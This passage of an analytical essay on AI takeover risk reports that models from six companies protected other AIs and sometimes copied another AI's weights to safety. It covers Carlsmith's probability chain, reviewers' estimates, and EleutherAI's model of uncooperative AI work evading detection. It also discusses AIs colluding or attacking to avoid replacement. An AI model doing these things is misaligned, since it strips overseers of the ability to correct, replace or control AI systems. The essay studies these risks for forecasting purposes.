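Models from all six companies protected other AIs, so separate developers can end up with the same fault. This may limit how much safety people gain from having several AI companies. But the models responded differently to more reasoning, which in the replication made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to copy another AI's weights to safety and made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to.

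Abram Demski warned that companies using similar methods and data could produce similar AIs. He adds that one AI's output can get into another's training data and make the second act like the first. Companies may also copy a successful rival's methods, including their faults.

Similar AIs might all refuse to join a plot, or all agree. Suppose each of three AIs has a 40% chance of refusing and warning people. If their decisions are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one warns people. If they always decide the same way, the chance is 40%. People would then also be less likely to see one AI try and fail before all of them try together.

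But different companies' AIs may not be so alike. Companies adapt their models to different jobs, which may give the models different goals even if the underlying methods are the same. Even similar AIs could be rivals, as copies of one model could, for example if each wanted its own company to control the world.

### Losing control without an attempt

Several AIs could also leave people without control even if none of them tried to take it. In one scenario, every large company lets an AI set its prices, choose its suppliers and decide whom to hire. Each AI does what its owner asks. A company that leaves these decisions to people is slower and loses customers, so it hands them over to an AI too. Governments do the same with their budgets and armies because they fear falling behind. After thirty years, nobody understands the system well enough to run it without AI, and switching the AIs off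 would cause a famine.

People could lose as much control as in a successful takeover without any AIs plotting against them. Removing every scheming AI would prevent a joint takeover, but this loss of control could happen with AIs that had never schemed. An informer among the AIs wouldn't help, because there would be no plot to report. To prevent it, people would need to keep the ability to do important work themselves, or at least to change what the AIs were doing, even when that made them less competitive.

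It can be hard to tell from outside whether AIs are working together to gain control or gaining it without a shared plan. If a group of AIs gradually acquires control of a country's power stations, they may be carrying out a plan, or each may have been chosen because it was the cheapest operator available.

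## How authors arrive at a probability

Some authors have tried to estimate probabilities from arguments like these. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case for worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and then multiplies the six probabilities together.

His premises are about AIs that plan ahead, understand what they would gain from power over humans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, strategy or scientific research. In the table, "capable planners" means these AIs.

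| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build capable planners at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways nobody intended and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
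| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise is about whether losing control would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future, not about who wins. The disempowerment premise covers whether AIs would succeed against humans. If Carlsmith had put that premise at 95% instead of 40%, his total would have been about 12%.

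Carlsmith calls his numbers highly unstable. His low guesses for the premises give a total of about 1%, his high guesses give about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He would have had to raise the probability of the disempowerment premise to about 78% to reach 10% by changing that premise alone.

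### Why Carlsmith chose 40%

The 40% is a judgement, not a calculation. Damage of $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of everyone losing control, which is a reason for a lower probability. But a world in which AIs have done that much damage has probably already failed to respond properly to smaller incidents, which is a reason for a higher one.

Carlsmith is hopeful partly because an AI can be better than any human and still have limits. It would also face defenders with better tools than people had in 2021, including other AIs. Frightening incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or worldwide bans. After several nuclear accidents, the United States and other countries built much less nuclear power than they might have, and people have largely avoided cloning humans, though they might have been able to.

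But people may correct an AI's behaviour without correcting its aims, and more capable AIs will be better at predicting when people would catch them. Misbehaviour could therefore become rarer as it becomes more dangerous. Some developers might also carry on even if everyone understood the risk. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about it in the 1980s.

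He thinks people have a better chance if AI improves slowly, because they have more time to learn from failures. His 40% is therefore an average over slower and faster futures, to which he would give quite different probabilities.

### What the 40% is a probability of

Carlsmith's figure is conditional on AIs having done over $1 trillion of damage. That leaves out attempts that people stop early, so the figure isn't the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures with one takeover attempt each, people stop 75 of the attempts before they do much harm. The other 25 pass the $1 trillion mark, and ten of those end in a takeover. The disempowerment premise then has a probability of 40% (10 out of 25), but the success probability is 10% (10 out of 100).

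The condition also includes AIs that never attempt a takeover but do enormous damage in other ways, as an AI might by stealing money or seizing a power grid for some limited purpose. If 10 of the 25 damaging cases were like this, and there were no takeover attempts outside those 25, the 10 takeovers would have come from 15 attempts, and the success probability would be 67%.

Carlsmith also counts the damage and the disempowerment in aggregate, so several AIs could contribute to them over many years without any one having to succeed alone. The premise is therefore closer to a claim about a series of attempts than about a single attempt.

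### What the reviewers gave instead

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review his argument. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers. In 2023 Carlsmith added 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events. The table compares four estimates. Its last column substitutes each figure for the disempowerment premise into Carlsmith's chain and keeps his other numbers unchanged.

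| Who | Disempowerment premise | All six premises | Carlsmith's total with only this premise changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Soares | 95% | 69% | 12% |

The superforecasters and Soares differ by a factor of 19 on the disempowerment premise. But even if Carlsmith had been certain of that premise, his total would have been only 13%. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 40% for it and kept his other figures, his total would still have been 29%. Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is therefore about whether dangerous AIs will exist and whether people will use them.

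Soares chose the numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* off the cuff. His main reason for the 95% is that few AIs would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. He thinks small improvements in the quality of thought can make a large difference to what it achieves. For example, he says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. AI might go from harmless to unstoppable so quickly that there would be hardly any time for a costly failure first.

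Carlsmith found this example fairly persuasive, and said he had been thinking of changing his figure to reflect a closer link between great damage and full disempowerment. He was less convinced that technologies stay useless until they suddenly work. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and planes needed years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

Soares also expects people to waste any warning they get, and like Yudkowsky he cites governments' failure to ban risky virus research after Covid-19. Carlsmith answered with an imaginary case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people stop it only by turning off the entire internet. He thinks this could lead to bans on research and to countries threatening to bomb any large computing cluster. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's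 minds, but he doubts an AI would be strong enough to cause it and still too weak to take over.

Lifland emphasises that many organisations could build a dangerous AI. To be safe, people have to reach a situation in which nobody deploys an AI that can disempower humanity, so stopping one system isn't enough. Lifland thinks this could justify very high probabilities of failure. His argument is a good reason to expect that some attempt will eventually succeed, but a much weaker reason to expect that any particular attempt will.

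### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

Soares and Lifland think Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises pushes his answer down. People are reluctant to call anything 95% likely, because it sounds overconfident. If they give each premise about 50% to seem reasonable, the result is 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". Soares's own figures may illustrate it, since he got 77% from a version of the argument with three premises and 69% from the version with six.

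The error can also arise when premises share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will handle AI competently. If they do, AIs have a 30% chance of causing great damage, and such damage has a 10% chance of leading to disempowerment. If they don't, the chances are 90% and 80%. The overall chance of great damage is then 60%. Great damage would be evidence that governments are incompetent, so the chance of disempowerment after it is 62.5%, and the chance of both is 37.5%. Someone who overlooked this evidence would average 10% and 80% to get 45%, and would put the chance of both at only 27%.

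Carlsmith tries to avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the same premises without those conditions. Multiplying the probabilities of Thorstad's premises would be correct only if the premises were independent, which they plainly aren't.

Carlsmith accepts that people may not adjust enough for what they have assumed, but replies that some predictions really do need several things to go a particular way. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is very unlikely, even if it is described as a single event. He also wrote a version of his own argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and it again came to about 5%. He already knew the result of his six-premise version, however, which weakens the support this agreement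 provides.

The result also depends on which outcome an author divides into steps. Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, but Soares points out that one could equally list what must happen for people to survive. In his example, they need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people might survive even if one or more of these conditions is missing. Even a 20% chance of survival in that case would raise the overall chance of survival to 38%.

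Lifland would also start from a good outcome, much as a board-game player aims for a position that is likely to win. Carlsmith thinks this brings in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse obedient AIs. Lifland answered that it would still help to ask which situations are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

All this matters much more for an overall risk than for a success probability, which is a single step in estimating that risk. But someone estimating the success probability can make a similar mistake by picturing an average AI and forgetting that the AI has decided to attack. A well-calibrated AI would attack only if it thought its chances were good enough.

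### Which attempt the number describes

Two people can agree on how likely each kind of attempt is to succeed and still give very different overall probabilities if they expect different kinds of AI to make the attempts. The table illustrates this with invented chances of success for three kinds of attacker, comparing a future in which most attempts come from weak AIs with one in which most come from strong AIs.

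| Attacker | Chance of success | Share of attempts if most are weak | Share of attempts if most are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Superintelligence with capable opponents | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Superintelligence with no serious opposition | 95% | 10% | 60% |
| **Average success probability** | | **25%** | **70%** |

The average in the first future is 0.60 × 5% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 25%. In the second it is about 70%, although no attacker is more likely to win than in the first.

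Soares and Carlsmith seem to have different attackers in mind. An AI meets Carlsmith's definition if it beats the best humans at some important tasks, even if it is worse at others. Soares says he replaced this with his own idea of a worrying AI, one that can think deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as designing lethal microscopic machines. Much of his thinking is about AIs that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. Carlsmith asked how Soares's estimates would change if AI improved more slowly or if such an advantage were harder to gain. Soares replied that the case for its being possible seemed pretty open-and-shut to him.

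The contested cases are also hard to estimate. If the 40% in the table could be anything from 10% to 80%, the average for the first future would range from about 16% to 37%. That range is still narrower than the gap between the two futures.

The probability also depends on whether an author averages over attempts or over possible futures. In one future, nine weak AIs attack and fail, and governments then ban the technology. In another, a single strong AI attacks and wins. One attempt in ten succeeds, but half of the futures end in a takeover. If weak AIs make hurried attempts because they expect to be replaced, their many failures will lower the success rate per attempt but may hardly change the share of futures that end in a takeover.

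Overall estimates of takeover, such as Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69%, don't show how likely an attempt is to succeed, because they also depend on how likely AIs are to scheme and to get an opportunity. In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have a 10% chance of success if they attack. That figure is for an attempt itself, but it comes from a story whose writers chose how strong each side would be.

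### Five attempts at 10%

Small chances add up over repeated attempts. If five independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), close to Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment. His figure is therefore consistent with either one attempt that has a 40% chance of success or five that have a 10% chance each.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the total depends heavily on how they are connected.

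| How the five attempts are connected | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10% chance each | 41% |
| A 10% chance each, but all would succeed or all would fail | 10% |
| Either 1% each or 19% each, with equal probability | 35% |
| A 10% chance each, but every failure has an even chance of ending the series | 18% |
| Chances that rise from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% | 85% |

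Takeover attempts could succeed or fail together if they all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether an AI can run a power grid without people. In that case, four failed attempts would be good evidence that a fifth would fail too, unless AIs were improving faster than the defences.

### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative work

Instead of assigning a probability to each premise, EleutherAI, a research group, built a mathematical model in 2026 of whether people can keep control as AIs do more of the work of building new AIs. It divides that work into two pools. Cooperative work makes the next generation of AIs easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work makes it harder. The main variable is the uncooperative share of AI work, u, which starts at 5%. If n is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI work, u changes at the rate

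u′ = 1.75 × (n − u)

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour. One unit is the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, roughly seven months on EleutherAI's central estimate. The amount of new uncooperative work, before dividing by the total, is

(1 − f)(kc + kh + ru)

Here c is the cooperative share of AI work and h is the amount of human work compared with AI work. The rate of "leakage", in which people or cooperative AIs accidentally produce uncooperative AIs, is k, which EleutherAI sets at 0.062. The rate r describes how well uncooperative work reproduces itself, with r = 1 meaning as well as cooperative work does. The fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed is f, which starts at about 28%.

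At the start, human work is about five times as large as AI work and n is about 5%, so u stays roughly constant. If human work shrank to almost nothing and the other values stayed the same, n would be about 8%, because uncooperative work reproducing itself would be a larger part of the total. The uncooperative share would then start to rise. The fraction fixed can also rise as people and cooperative AIs find and repair problems, or fall as AI systems become more complex and uncooperative AIs learn to avoid detection.

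Under EleutherAI's central estimates, AI work overtakes human work after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later and eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary. Modest changes to the inputs change the result a great deal.

| Change to the central estimates | Uncooperative share in the long run |
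|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on | About 1.5% |

With slightly more pessimistic values, uncooperative work takes over the whole pool. The inputs that matter most are among the hardest to measure. EleutherAI has little evidence about how well uncooperative work reproduces itself and sets r at 1 mainly as a neutral starting point. It also treats all current misbehaviour as if it could pass itself on to later AIs, a simplification it says is false today but expects to become more accurate.

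When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the simulated worlds ended well. This doesn't imply a 65% chance of a takeover, because the draws deliberately included some very high leakage rates, and the model doesn't include a takeover attempt or any open fight between the two pools. An AI can also count as uncooperative without wanting power. EleutherAI considers the model less informative once the uncooperative share is large, which is when such a fight would be most likely.

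The model could still help to estimate how many AIs would be on each side of a conflict, which affects the attackers' chance of winning. In an illustrative case, all AIs together have a strength of 200, humans have a strength of 100, and the earlier contest function has m = 3. If AIs with 25% of the total AI strength attack and the rest defend humans, the attackers have 50 against 250 and a 0.8% chance of winning. If AIs with 75% attack, each side has 150 and the chance is 50%.

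But EleutherAI's share is of tasks, not AIs. If AIs are uncooperative on 25% of tasks, a quarter of the AIs might be disloyal all the time, or every AI might be disloyal a quarter of the time. In the second case, people couldn't assume that three-quarters of the AIs would defend them, because every AI might join the same attack.
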